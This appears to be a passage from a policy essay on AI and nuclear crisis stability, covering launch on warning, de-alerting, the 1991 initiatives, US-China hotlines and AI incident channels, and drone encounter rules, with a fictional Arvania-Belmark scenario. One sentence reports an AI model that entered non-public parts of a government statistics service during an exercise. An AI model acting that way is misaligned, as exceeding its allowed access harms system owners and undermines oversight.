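The simplest way to remove the deadline is to give up launch on warning. The president would wait to see whether nuclear weapons exploded, and then decide what to do with the weapons that remained. If the alarm was false, that would be clear within half an hour.

The United States would lose less by waiting than the hurried procedure suggests. In Blair's timetable, American submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Bombers can take off to escape an attack and still turn back. Only the missiles in silos have to be launched before the warheads arrive, and each carried a single warhead when Chambers and colleagues studied them.

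Waiting works only if the submarines survive and somebody can still send them orders. AI-aided tracking threatens their survival, although finding nearly all the submarines at once would be very hard. Communication with them may be more vulnerable, and Chambers and colleagues include communications that can survive an attack among their main recommendations.

They nevertheless oppose giving up launch on warning, because a Russian planner who knew that American missiles would stay in their silos could count on destroying them and might find a first strike more tempting. Their own analysis weakens this argument, since they also think Russia would almost certainly fail to destroy a large part of the American arsenal unless it became far better at finding submarines. The case for giving up launch on warning is also weaker if they are right that a mass launch on a false alarm is extremely unlikely.

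So the choice is between two very unlikely disasters, and there is no record from which to calculate the probability of either. Chambers and colleagues said that a higher risk of miscalculation would be a reason to revisit the question, but in 2019 they saw no such increase. Since then, armed Americans have headed towards a Chinese ship because of an AI-written intelligence report. That is the kind of change that should reopen the question, even though the report was not a missile warning. In September 2026, Kimball urged the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

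The United States and Russia could give up launch on warning and keep their warning satellites. PBS argues that the more important role of warning systems has been to reassure American and Russian leaders that nobody was attacking them. The systems could still do this if no launch depended on them.

### Off alert, in storage, or quiet

Taking missiles off alert physically delays a launch, whereas a president can reverse a policy with one phone call, even in a panic. Technicians can lock open a switch in the silo so that the engine will not ignite, or remove the warhead and store it elsewhere. Returning the missile to service may then take hours or days, depending on the method.

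Storing warheads apart from missiles gives leaders the most time, and the trucks and cranes needed to reunite them are hard to hide. However, it concentrates many weapons in a few storage sites that an enemy could bomb. It also cannot be used on submarines on patrol, which have to carry their warheads. A country that wants both long decision times and a secure arsenal would keep armed submarines at sea and store the warheads for its land-based missiles separately.

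Suspending tests and exercises in a crisis is cheaper, and there is good reason to do it because they have caused alarms before. The November 1979 alarm came from a test on a live computer, after NORAD's request for a separate test computer had failed for lack of money. The alarm of 6 June 1980 came from a deliberate attempt to reproduce a fault. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one appeared to follow such an unusual path that American officers convened a threat assessment conference, according to Hart and Goldwater. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

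None of these events came close to starting a war, but each would have been more dangerous if leaders had been expecting an attack. Armed forces would lose some practice during the suspension, and a government might have to cancel an exercise it had planned as a show of strength. If a government could not cancel a missile test, notifying the other side would help.

### What Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991

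The best precedent for rapidly lowering alert levels is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that all American strategic bombers would "immediately standdown from their alert posture" (speech text, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library). The next day, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the crews of 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991).

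Bush also cut tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields and ships. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, the United States pledged to eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and reduce its stock of nuclear bombs by about two-thirds. On 5 October Mikhail Gorbachev largely matched these cuts and said the Soviet Union would also take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert.

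Bush acted alone because a treaty would have taken too long. The failed coup against Gorbachev in August had convinced him that political turmoil threatened control of Soviet nuclear weapons, and American intelligence had noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces during the coup, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Moving so quickly meant that nobody verified the cuts. The two sides exchanged no data on how many tactical weapons they had at the start, so later Russian claims of a 75% reduction are hard to interpret. They also disagreed about what counted as "central storage", where some of the naval warheads were to go. The Americans meant places far from the ships and submarines, while the Russians meant any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear custodians, even one at a naval base. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a verifiable treaty, but the United States was not ready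 for them, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success, crediting them with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, more than any treaty has. Koch notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the total American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Russia said in 2004 that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, but the reductions seem to have continued, and in 2018 it declared the initiatives "fully relevant".

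The 1991 initiatives are less useful as a precedent for giving leaders more time to decide. Presidents never had to decide within minutes whether to use bombers, because bombers can take off and wait. The Minuteman IIs were already due for retirement under the START treaty, and newer American missiles stayed on alert. Bush also halted work on mobile land-based missiles, which would have been harder to destroy, so a president would have been under less pressure to launch them. The initiatives show that two rivals can lower their readiness within days without a treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union did so as the Cold War was ending, not during a confrontation.

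### Would a crisis set off a race?

A country that takes its missiles off alert may want to restore them when war threatens. Its rival might see the work begin and either rush to restore its own missiles or attack before the first country had finished. In a 2010 review, the Obama administration rejected lower alert rates for land-based missiles partly for this reason. Chambers and colleagues add that a race to restore alert would bring nuclear weapons into a crisis sooner, and that crews would lose skill while the missiles were off alert and make more mistakes when called back.

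The objection is serious for a country whose whole arsenal is on land, but weaker for one with submarines at sea, because an enemy that struck during the re-alerting would still face retaliation from the submarines. Winning the race would also bring little advantage if both sides lowered readiness together and neither could restore enough missiles in a day or two to disarm the other. Such an arrangement would require inspections, or at least visible obstacles to re-alerting, which the 1991 initiatives lacked.

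Nuclear powers already face some risk of a re-alerting race. American bombers have been off alert since 1991, and the United States plans to ready them and send more submarines to sea in a severe enough crisis. Arvania and Belmark alarmed each other by moving launchers that had not been taken off alert. Taking more weapons off alert would add to such movements. But a re-alerting race could occur only in a crisis, while keeping missiles ready to fire leaves the danger of false warnings in place every day.

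A government could reduce the risk of a race to return forces to alert by deciding in advance which ones it would restore first. Sending submarines to sea makes an arsenal harder to destroy without making a sudden strike from silos any easier, so it should come before putting warheads back on land-based missiles. The rival may still be alarmed, especially if its software classifies every departure from port as preparation for war.

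### Would AI save minutes or spend them?

*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) argues that AI could give leaders more time by presenting relevant information quickly and accurately. Some tools for this are in development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was building for the US Space Force in 2024. The software was meant to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a malfunctioning sensor.

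In the first half of 1980, American command posts held 69 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 2,159 routine ones. Such filters would rule out the harmless cases sooner and leave officers more time for the others.

The old false alarms show where in the warning system the software would have to run. A program that recognised missiles by their heat would not have helped on 3 June 1980, because the false data never came from a sensor. A much simpler program that compared each command post's screen with the raw sensor data could have caught that error, and the one in November 1979, in seconds. Higgins recommends using several AI systems trained on different data, and keeping the warning network able to work without AI.

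Checking an attack warning faster does not automatically give the president more time to decide. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop feared that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster. If a screen shows "attack confirmed" at minute 2 instead of minute 4, the general on the phone may expect an answer two minutes earlier. Armed forces could also use the time saved to prepare missiles sooner or add another round of targeting.

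Governments could guard against this by barring advisers from recommending a launch until radar has confirmed the satellites' warning, however early the software produces its assessment. Exercises could then measure how many minutes the president had left for questions instead of how quickly the order went out. No such rule can create enough time if a missile comes from a nearby submarine, and the only real remedy in that case is being able to retaliate later.

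AI might give leaders more time by warning of an attack before launch than by detecting missiles afterward. Chambers and colleagues thought that better intelligence about an enemy's preparations offered more decision time than better missile sensors, partly because American attention to such signs had declined since the Cold War. Hours of notice are more useful than seconds, but they help only if officials use them to question the warning. Belmark's 78% estimate was an early warning of this kind, and it gave the president a reason to hurry.

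Simpler changes can also save minutes. Chambers and colleagues wanted senior advisers to practise nuclear decisions every year so that nobody would have to learn the procedure during an attack. They judged better preparation and procedures the most cost-effective improvement. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing any AI proposal with simpler changes that might achieve the same result.

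### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning but says it does not rely on it. In practice, this leaves the decision to whoever is president at the time. Each silo missile carries one warhead, partly so that attacking it would waste Russian weapons. No treaty now stops the United States from adding warheads to these missiles. Adding them would make the silos more attractive targets and strengthen the case for launching early.

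Russia has more to lose by waiting because it depends more heavily on land-based missiles. Its published doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues reported that Moscow had shown little interest in lowering readiness jointly. They also noted that Russia and China kept most of their mobile nuclear forces in garrison or port in peacetime, and took this as a sign that neither feared a surprise attack. Keeping forces there also means that both countries would have to move large numbers of them in a crisis, which an opponent's software could misread.

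China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which gave its leaders plenty of time to decide. But the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building silos and warning satellites and working towards launch on warning. If it succeeds, its officers will have to sort real warnings from false ones under the same pressure as the Americans in 1980, quite possibly with AI doing much of the sorting from the start.

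## Do hotlines and other crisis channels work when they are needed?

Extra time helps leaders most if they can use it to find out what the other side meant. One exchange of messages could clear up both sides' misunderstandings at Cape Hallam. But governments have found it easier to build a channel than to get the other side to use it.

### Twelve hours for one letter

CSIS notes that diplomatic cables took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, the first clear sign that he might settle, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with harder terms. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy handed its coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev accepted a settlement on 28 October, he had his answer read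 on the radio to save time.

The American and Soviet governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and the link opened that August. It used teleprinters, not a red telephone, to exchange written messages between the Pentagon and Moscow over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Writing gave leaders time to think, left a record, and avoided the risk that an interpreter on a live call might soften or miss a phrase. Crews tested the line every hour, so they would probably find a fault before the line was needed in a crisis.

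### The hotline in 1967 and 1973

The hotline's first crisis was the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. In one of the plainest and most useful messages, Johnson told Kosygin where the planes were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an attack on Egypt.

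Two days later Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military" unless Israel stopped within hours. Johnson's advisers had Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, check that the Russian text contained the words "including military." Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, but he also moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day, but the hotline was only part of the reason, since Israel had already taken most of the ground it wanted.

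The hotline achieved less in October 1973. Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon used it on the 23rd to argue about a broken ceasefire between Israel and Egypt. The next night Brezhnev sent a much more dangerous message, that the Soviet Union might act alone in Egypt. He sent it through Dobrynin instead, who read it to Henry Kissinger by telephone. Kissinger and other officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. They wanted Moscow to notice, and did not use the hotline to explain that the alert was only a warning. Brezhnev dropped the idea of acting alone the following day.

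A crisis channel can reassure an opponent only if the government using it wants to. Johnson used the hotline to prevent a misunderstanding about US aircraft, but US officials in 1973 wanted Moscow to worry.

### Rules for warships at sea

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The hotline connected national leaders, so it was no help to captains whose ships were a hundred metres apart.

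The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to stay clear of the other navy's formations and use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. It barred them from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships or shining searchlights at the bridge. Naval attachés handled complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss them. By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s.

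The rules covered acts that both crews could see, so neither side needed inspections. Officers could also complain to their counterparts without starting a public quarrel. But the agreement did not settle where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988, Soviet vessels bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters Moscow claimed.

### Half an hour's notice of the Oreshnik

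The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, handle more routine traffic. They run around the clock and send notices, mostly about arms control treaties, in fixed formats. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) sees a benefit in the short, formatted messages because governments have to settle technical and organisational questions in advance to agree on what the forms should contain.

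The centres can also carry unscheduled messages. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, and American satellites were bound to detect the launch. Russia warned the United States through the centres, about half an hour beforehand according to the Kremlin. American officers therefore knew a launch was coming and could check whether the missile behaved as Moscow had said it would.

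In the CSIS essay, Williams and Smith Adamopoulos rightly present this as proof of the centres' value. The message also helped Moscow, because it made Washington less likely to misread the launch and so made it less risky to threaten Ukraine and its allies with a nuclear-capable missile.

The centres may now become less reliable, because much of their traffic came from the strategic arms treaty that expired in February 2026. With fewer routine messages to exchange, officers would get less practice for handling an unusual one.

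### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews of the Russian warning radars. They saw a large rocket rising from the Norwegian Sea area, on a path like that of a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated his briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

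Specialists disagree about how close this came to a real decision, and some think the story has been exaggerated in retelling. Norway had given notice as it was supposed to, but the notice did not get from the Russian government office that received it to the crews who needed it.

Software could fix that fault cheaply. A notice in a standard format could go straight into the warning system, which would show the expected time, place and direction beside any matching track. The system should not delete the track, because an attacker could send a false notice to hide a real missile. Officers would still have to compare the track with the notice.

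The United States and Russia agreed in 1998 on a more ambitious remedy, a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data. They signed a detailed agreement in 2000 but never opened the centre.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have several crisis lines, and American officials have repeatedly failed to get an answer on them. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, lists the main cases. Calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence telephone link went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

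The 2001 collision killed the Chinese pilot and left 24 Americans in Chinese custody. Amanda Hsiao of the International Crisis Group told the South China Morning Post that it took about 11 days to reach a breakthrough, and that a similar crisis would now take much longer to resolve. After the balloon incident, Beijing said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call between defence ministers. Victor Cha of CSIS, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, called this rejection of channels "worrying".

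The defence link would be slow even with a willing partner, since either side has to give 48 hours' notice of a call.

China does accept some calls. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Milley later told Congress that intelligence about Chinese fears had prompted the calls. Chinese diplomats also met the US secretary of state in Munich two weeks after the balloon fell. The lines seem to work better for planned reassurance than for sudden incidents in which one government blames the other.

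### Why a government may prefer not to answer

Some of the silence comes from how the Chinese state makes decisions. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) examines why Beijing ignores American crisis lines. Carla Freeman, quoted in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), says nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has chosen a response. That can take days, and an officer who picks up the phone earlier risks saying something the leaders will later contradict.

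Other reasons are strategic. The "seatbelts" in Freeman and McFarland's title recall an old Chinese complaint that crisis lines protect American crews from the consequences of operating so close to China. Washington may send fewer patrols if it worries that a collision could escalate. The Oreshnik notice suggests that the complaint is partly right, since a channel can make bold behaviour safer. But a government that relies on this fear to discourage patrols must also accept the risk that a collision does escalate.

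A government may also refuse to talk to punish the other side, as China did when it cancelled military talks after Pelosi's visit. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that China has repeatedly avoided its hotline with the Philippines but agreed to set one up with Vietnam's navy. The paper interprets these choices as part of a calculated approach to escalation risk, and suggests that American planners use China's willingness to engage as an indicator of that risk.

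An unanswered call is a useful warning of an attack only if the other government usually answers. Suppose a government ignores 90% of calls when it is planning an attack and 80% when something has gone wrong by accident. An unanswered call should then multiply the caller's estimate of the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which is almost no change. If the government still ignored 90% of calls when planning an attack but only 10% after an accident, an unanswered call would multiply the odds by nine. Regular use therefore makes a channel more valuable but also makes an unexpected silence more frightening, so both sides would need a way to report a technical fault and a second line to try.

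Chinese leaders could approve a few answers in advance, so that a duty officer could respond without first consulting superiors. The officer could say that the message had arrived, that the leadership had it, and when to expect a reply, without committing Beijing to an explanation. The Jamestown Foundation suggests involving political commissars, the Communist Party's officers in the armed forces. This might also help, because an officer is more likely to answer if the Party's representative is in the room.

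### The US-China record since November 2025

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, met China's defence minister and announced that they had agreed to set up military channels to prevent and defuse incidents. Freeman and McFarland call such announcements "a longstanding ritual".

Talks on AI had been dormant for longer. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), an official session in Geneva in May 2024 went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks.

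On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials during trade consultations in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the AI exchanges at the consultations candid and constructive.

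Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and the visit produced two agreements. Both governments said they would establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in nearly identical sentences reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the Chinese statement was one page long and light on details.

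The memorandum seems to have remained unsigned into December. In mid-November, negotiators still hoped to finish it before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on the 19th, but disagreements within the US administration were slowing them down. This account comes from *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. No signing appears to have been announced in Shenzhen.

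It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its planned November session. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue. Afterwards, he described an understanding between the presidents on human involvement in military decisions, but in the AsiaOne story he did not mention separate talks between officials or any progress on the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

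Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported an agreement on nuclear risks, but EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) found only general language and no steps for carrying it out.

### What counts as an AI incident?

Neither the United States nor China has said publicly what would count as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) quotes Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

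Bessent spoke of either government notifying the other about a serious incident involving its own models. That would fit a case such as OpenAI's in June 2026, when a model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. It is less clear whether his description would cover a navy's drone that strays towards a foreign ship, or software that picks the wrong target. Those events might belong under the military memorandum, but a crisis would be a bad time to argue about which channel applies.

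The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 would be even harder to classify. The software did not break into any system or fire any weapon, and Beijing could not have asked about the error because it did not know about it.

A workable definition of a reportable incident could leave out the cause. Each government would send a notice if software acted outside its orders, or in a way the government could not explain, and the effects might reach the other side's armed forces, nuclear systems or essential services. The first message would need to give only the time, the place, the systems affected and whether the activity was continuing, without admitting fault. Governments would still have to judge which incidents to report, because officials would soon stop reading the notices if they covered every strange login.

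However, a government can report only what it knows, which Al-Sayed considers the main weakness of copying the risk reduction centres. Unlike missiles, the most advanced AI models belong to companies, and some recent break-ins became known only when companies disclosed them. Even with a perfect line to Beijing, Washington could learn of an incident from a company's blog post months later. American companies would need a legal duty to tell the government quickly. OpenAI has called for secure channels between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but such channels would help little if companies could choose what to report.

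MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to use the AI dialogue to share testing methods, not to negotiate limits. At most, they would add a commitment that the two sides contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. This seems a sensible way to build working relationships, and experts who have met can call each other more easily. But the proposal does not specify which events a duty officer should report.

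### When events outrun the call

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He warned that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, according to Baptista and Chen. One country's defensive software might respond to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

A hotline is too slow to interrupt an exchange between automated programs. If two programs respond to each other every ten seconds and a call takes 15 minutes to arrange, they will have responded 90 times before anyone speaks. The software needs to pause the exchange before the call. Leaders can then use the call to decide whether to end the pause and to explain damage that neither of them ordered.

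Most nuclear crises would give people somewhat longer. In the Cape Hallam scenario, Arvania's satellites detect Belmark's launchers leaving their bases 15 minutes after the radar is destroyed. Suppose a Belmark duty officer had sent a message at 02:22: "You have destroyed a missile-warning radar. Was this your purpose?" Arvania's commanders, who thought they had hit an air-defence site, would have learned what Belmark believed they had destroyed. They would then have had an innocent explanation for the launcher movements that alarmed them at 02:36.

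The victim would have had to send the message, because Arvania did not know there was anything to explain. Governments could require duty officers to ask the other side what happened whenever a warning radar is lost, before anyone briefs a president.

Explaining an incident over a hotline may be harder when an AI system caused it. Johnson could say where his aircraft were going because he had sent them, while an operator whose AI system has attacked something may know only that it was not supposed to. "We do not know why our system did this" could be true, but an attacker might also say it to gain time.

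Jiang's hotline would let a government report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Often the government will only be able to say honestly that it is still investigating, and the other side has little reason to accept that by itself. The claim is more believable if the government also does something the other side can see. For example, Arvania could recall its drones from the area, or promise not to strike near Belmark's launcher bases for an hour, since Belmark would notice a violation. Arvania could explain the cause later, once engineers had read the logs.

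AI could also speed up the channel by translating messages as they arrive, but busy staff might then read a translated summary instead of the full text. A summary of Kosygin's warning of June 1967 might have said that he was "considering further steps", omitting the words Thompson went back to check. Leaders should get the full message in both languages, with a human translator available for disputed phrases.

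### Forged voices and signed messages

A fake phone call raised tension between nuclear powers long before modern AI. In November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were attacking Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. India said its minister had made no such call, and American diplomats helped clear up the confusion.

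The hoaxer had to sound convincing and needed some luck to get past the switchboard. Software now lets a caller hold a conversation in a particular minister's voice. A dedicated encrypted line is hard for an outsider to enter, so a fake is more likely to arrive through an ordinary phone call, a video or an urgent message forwarded to an adviser. The simplest defence is a rule that no threat or offer is treated as genuine until the other government has confirmed it on the official line, though this works only if someone answers that line.

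Digital signatures can protect written messages against forgery. Each government creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and hands the other to its rivals in person before any crisis. Its software uses the secret key and the exact text to compute a signature. The receiver uses the other key to check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if a forger has changed even one word. Each message also needs a time and a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine message, such as an order to stand down, and resend it a week later.

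A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed the message, but not that the president approved it, since a thief or a rebellious officer could have the key. Requiring two officials to sign with separate keys would make it harder to send an unauthorized message, but would add some delay. A signed message can also be false. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Nobody doubted that the reply came from Brezhnev, but Carter publicly called it inaccurate.

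### CATALINK, a hotline for several countries

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article on the Institute for Security and Technology's site, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The institute, an American non-profit, has spent several years developing CATALINK, a network meant to let leaders exchange short, secure messages even if the internet has failed. It would send them by several routes, so that cutting one cable or jamming one satellite would not stop the messages. The institute wants the designs to be open so that each government can check them for hidden access.

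The multilateral design addresses a gap, since the nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs and most of those pairs have no dedicated line. A war between India and Pakistan could quickly involve China and the United States. With a multilateral system, a message could go to all four capitals at once, so none would have to learn the news second-hand. A shared standard would also mean that governments didn't have to build and test dozens of separate systems.

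The network would matter most after fighting had damaged ordinary communications, because a president who has lost touch with half the armed forces especially needs to hear from the enemy. Such damage could come early in a war between countries whose satellites handle both nuclear and conventional command.

CATALINK has weaknesses too. A flaw in the shared design would affect every member at once. An open design does not guarantee that a leader's device matches it, so each government would want to build its own. North Korea's membership could look like acceptance of its arsenal, and Israel would have trouble joining a group of nuclear powers because it refuses to say whether it has nuclear weapons. Leaders may also be less frank in front of seven or eight others than in a private letter.

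In most of the failures involving China, the lines existed and the main problem was that nobody chose to answer them. A hardened network would have made no difference after the balloon incident. The two proposals are best judged separately because they suit different situations. Hardened equipment is for a war in which both leaders want to talk but cannot, while regular exchanges are for the much more common crisis in which one leader is unwilling to talk.

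### Rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles

In their 2021 paper *AI and International Stability*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. It would set rules for autonomous ships, aircraft and other vehicles that meet in disputed areas. Such rules could work without a hotline because they would be in place before the vehicles met.

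The rules are attractive mainly because they can cover behaviour instead of software. A rule against coming within 500 metres of a warship applies to a drone whether a person or a program controls it, and the warship's own radar can detect a violation.

Some of the 1972 rules would carry over more easily than others. The second column here is one possible version for machines.

| Rule for crews in 1972 | Version for uncrewed vehicles | Difficulty |
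|---|---|---|
| Do not aim weapons at the other side's ships | Do not approach head-on or switch on targeting radar | A small drone may itself be the weapon |
| Ships on surveillance keep their distance | Keep a fixed distance in metres | Small drones are hard to see in time |
| Announce manoeuvres with agreed signals | Broadcast the owner's identity and any loss of control | The signal reveals the drone's position, and others can imitate it |
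| Exchange information through naval attachés | A duty desk answers within minutes and both sides keep the logs | Logs may expose how the software works |

The agreement would also need a rule about salvage. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the drone's mother ship was nearby, and returned the drone five days later after diplomatic protests. An autonomous vehicle programmed to resist capture could turn a similar episode into a fight.

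Programs could follow some of the rules more consistently than captains, who may get angry or try to impress their crews. But a program may also apply a rule when an experienced captain would break it, for example by keeping a vessel on course because it has the right of way. Each navy would have to test its vehicles against the agreed rules, and the annual meeting would need engineers as well as admirals.

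Beijing might not agree to rules that make close encounters safer, for the same reason that it distrusts hotlines. In the western Pacific, American ships and drones patrol near China far more often than Chinese ones patrol near the United States, so Beijing may see such rules as permission for the patrols. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, both sailed far from home and harassed each other on fairly equal terms. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between crewed ships in 2014 and extended them to aircraft in 2015, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023.

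China may become more interested in an agreement as it sends more of its own uncrewed vessels into distant waters, where they will meet other navies with no base or mother ship nearby to help them. A first agreement could cover only loss of control and salvage. Both navies will lose drones, and neither gains much if the other mistakes a breakdown for an attack.

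## How do leaders back down without losing face?

Suppose Arvania's president reaches Belmark's president at 02:40, and each learns that the other was not preparing a nuclear attack. Belmark has still lost a radar, and its president has to explain to an angry country why it isn't retaliating. Arvania's president has to halt a successful air campaign and admit a mistake. A hotline can clear up the misunderstanding, but both leaders also need terms that let them stop without losing face.

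### The price of backing down

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. The idea comes mainly from James Fearon's 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model, two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does more damage the longer the public confrontation lasts. This helps each government judge whether the other is bluffing, because a leader who did not intend to fight would be reluctant to risk that damage. It can also make it hard for either leader to back down.

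A simplified version shows how. Let *S* be what a settlement is worth to a leader, *A* the audience cost of accepting it, and *W* what the leader expects to get by fighting on. The leader stops when

*S* − *A* > *W*.

Suppose *S* is 20, *W* is 5, and *A* starts at 4 and grows by 4 with each day of public threats. After two days *A* is 12, and the leader can still accept the settlement. After three days *A* is 16, and the leader would rather fight, even though the settlement is as good as it was at the start.

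Researchers disagree about how large audience costs are. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, estimated that they can be big enough for an American president to prefer fighting a war he will not win. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes research suggesting that earlier work overestimated them, and that voters care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the nation's reputation. Historical studies have also found few crises in which audience costs had much effect, and in most of those the public was already hawkish. If voters mainly judge competence, a leader who gets something in return for stopping should suffer less than one who simply gives way.

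*Autocratic Audience Costs* argues that dictators, too, can be punished at home for backing down, depending partly on whether domestic political groups are able and willing to act together against them. A dictator may worry more about a few generals than about voters.

Leaders also worry about their reputation abroad. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that governments in several major crises judged an opponent's threats mainly by its current power and interests, not by whether it had backed down before. The fear that a concession will invite further demands is harder to dismiss, because an opponent that has just gained something by making threats has a reason to try again.

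To work, a settlement therefore has to give each leader something to show at home, evidence that the other side is stopping too, and some assurance that no further demands will follow. The two governments need not agree on why the crisis ended. Arvania could announce that its air operation had achieved its aims, while Belmark could say that its show of readiness had deterred further attacks. Arvania could also quietly pay for a new radar.

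### Four crises compared

These crises ended in different ways, but in each one both governments had something to claim.

| | Cuba, 1962 | Kargil, 1999 | US and Iran, 2020 | India and Pakistan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
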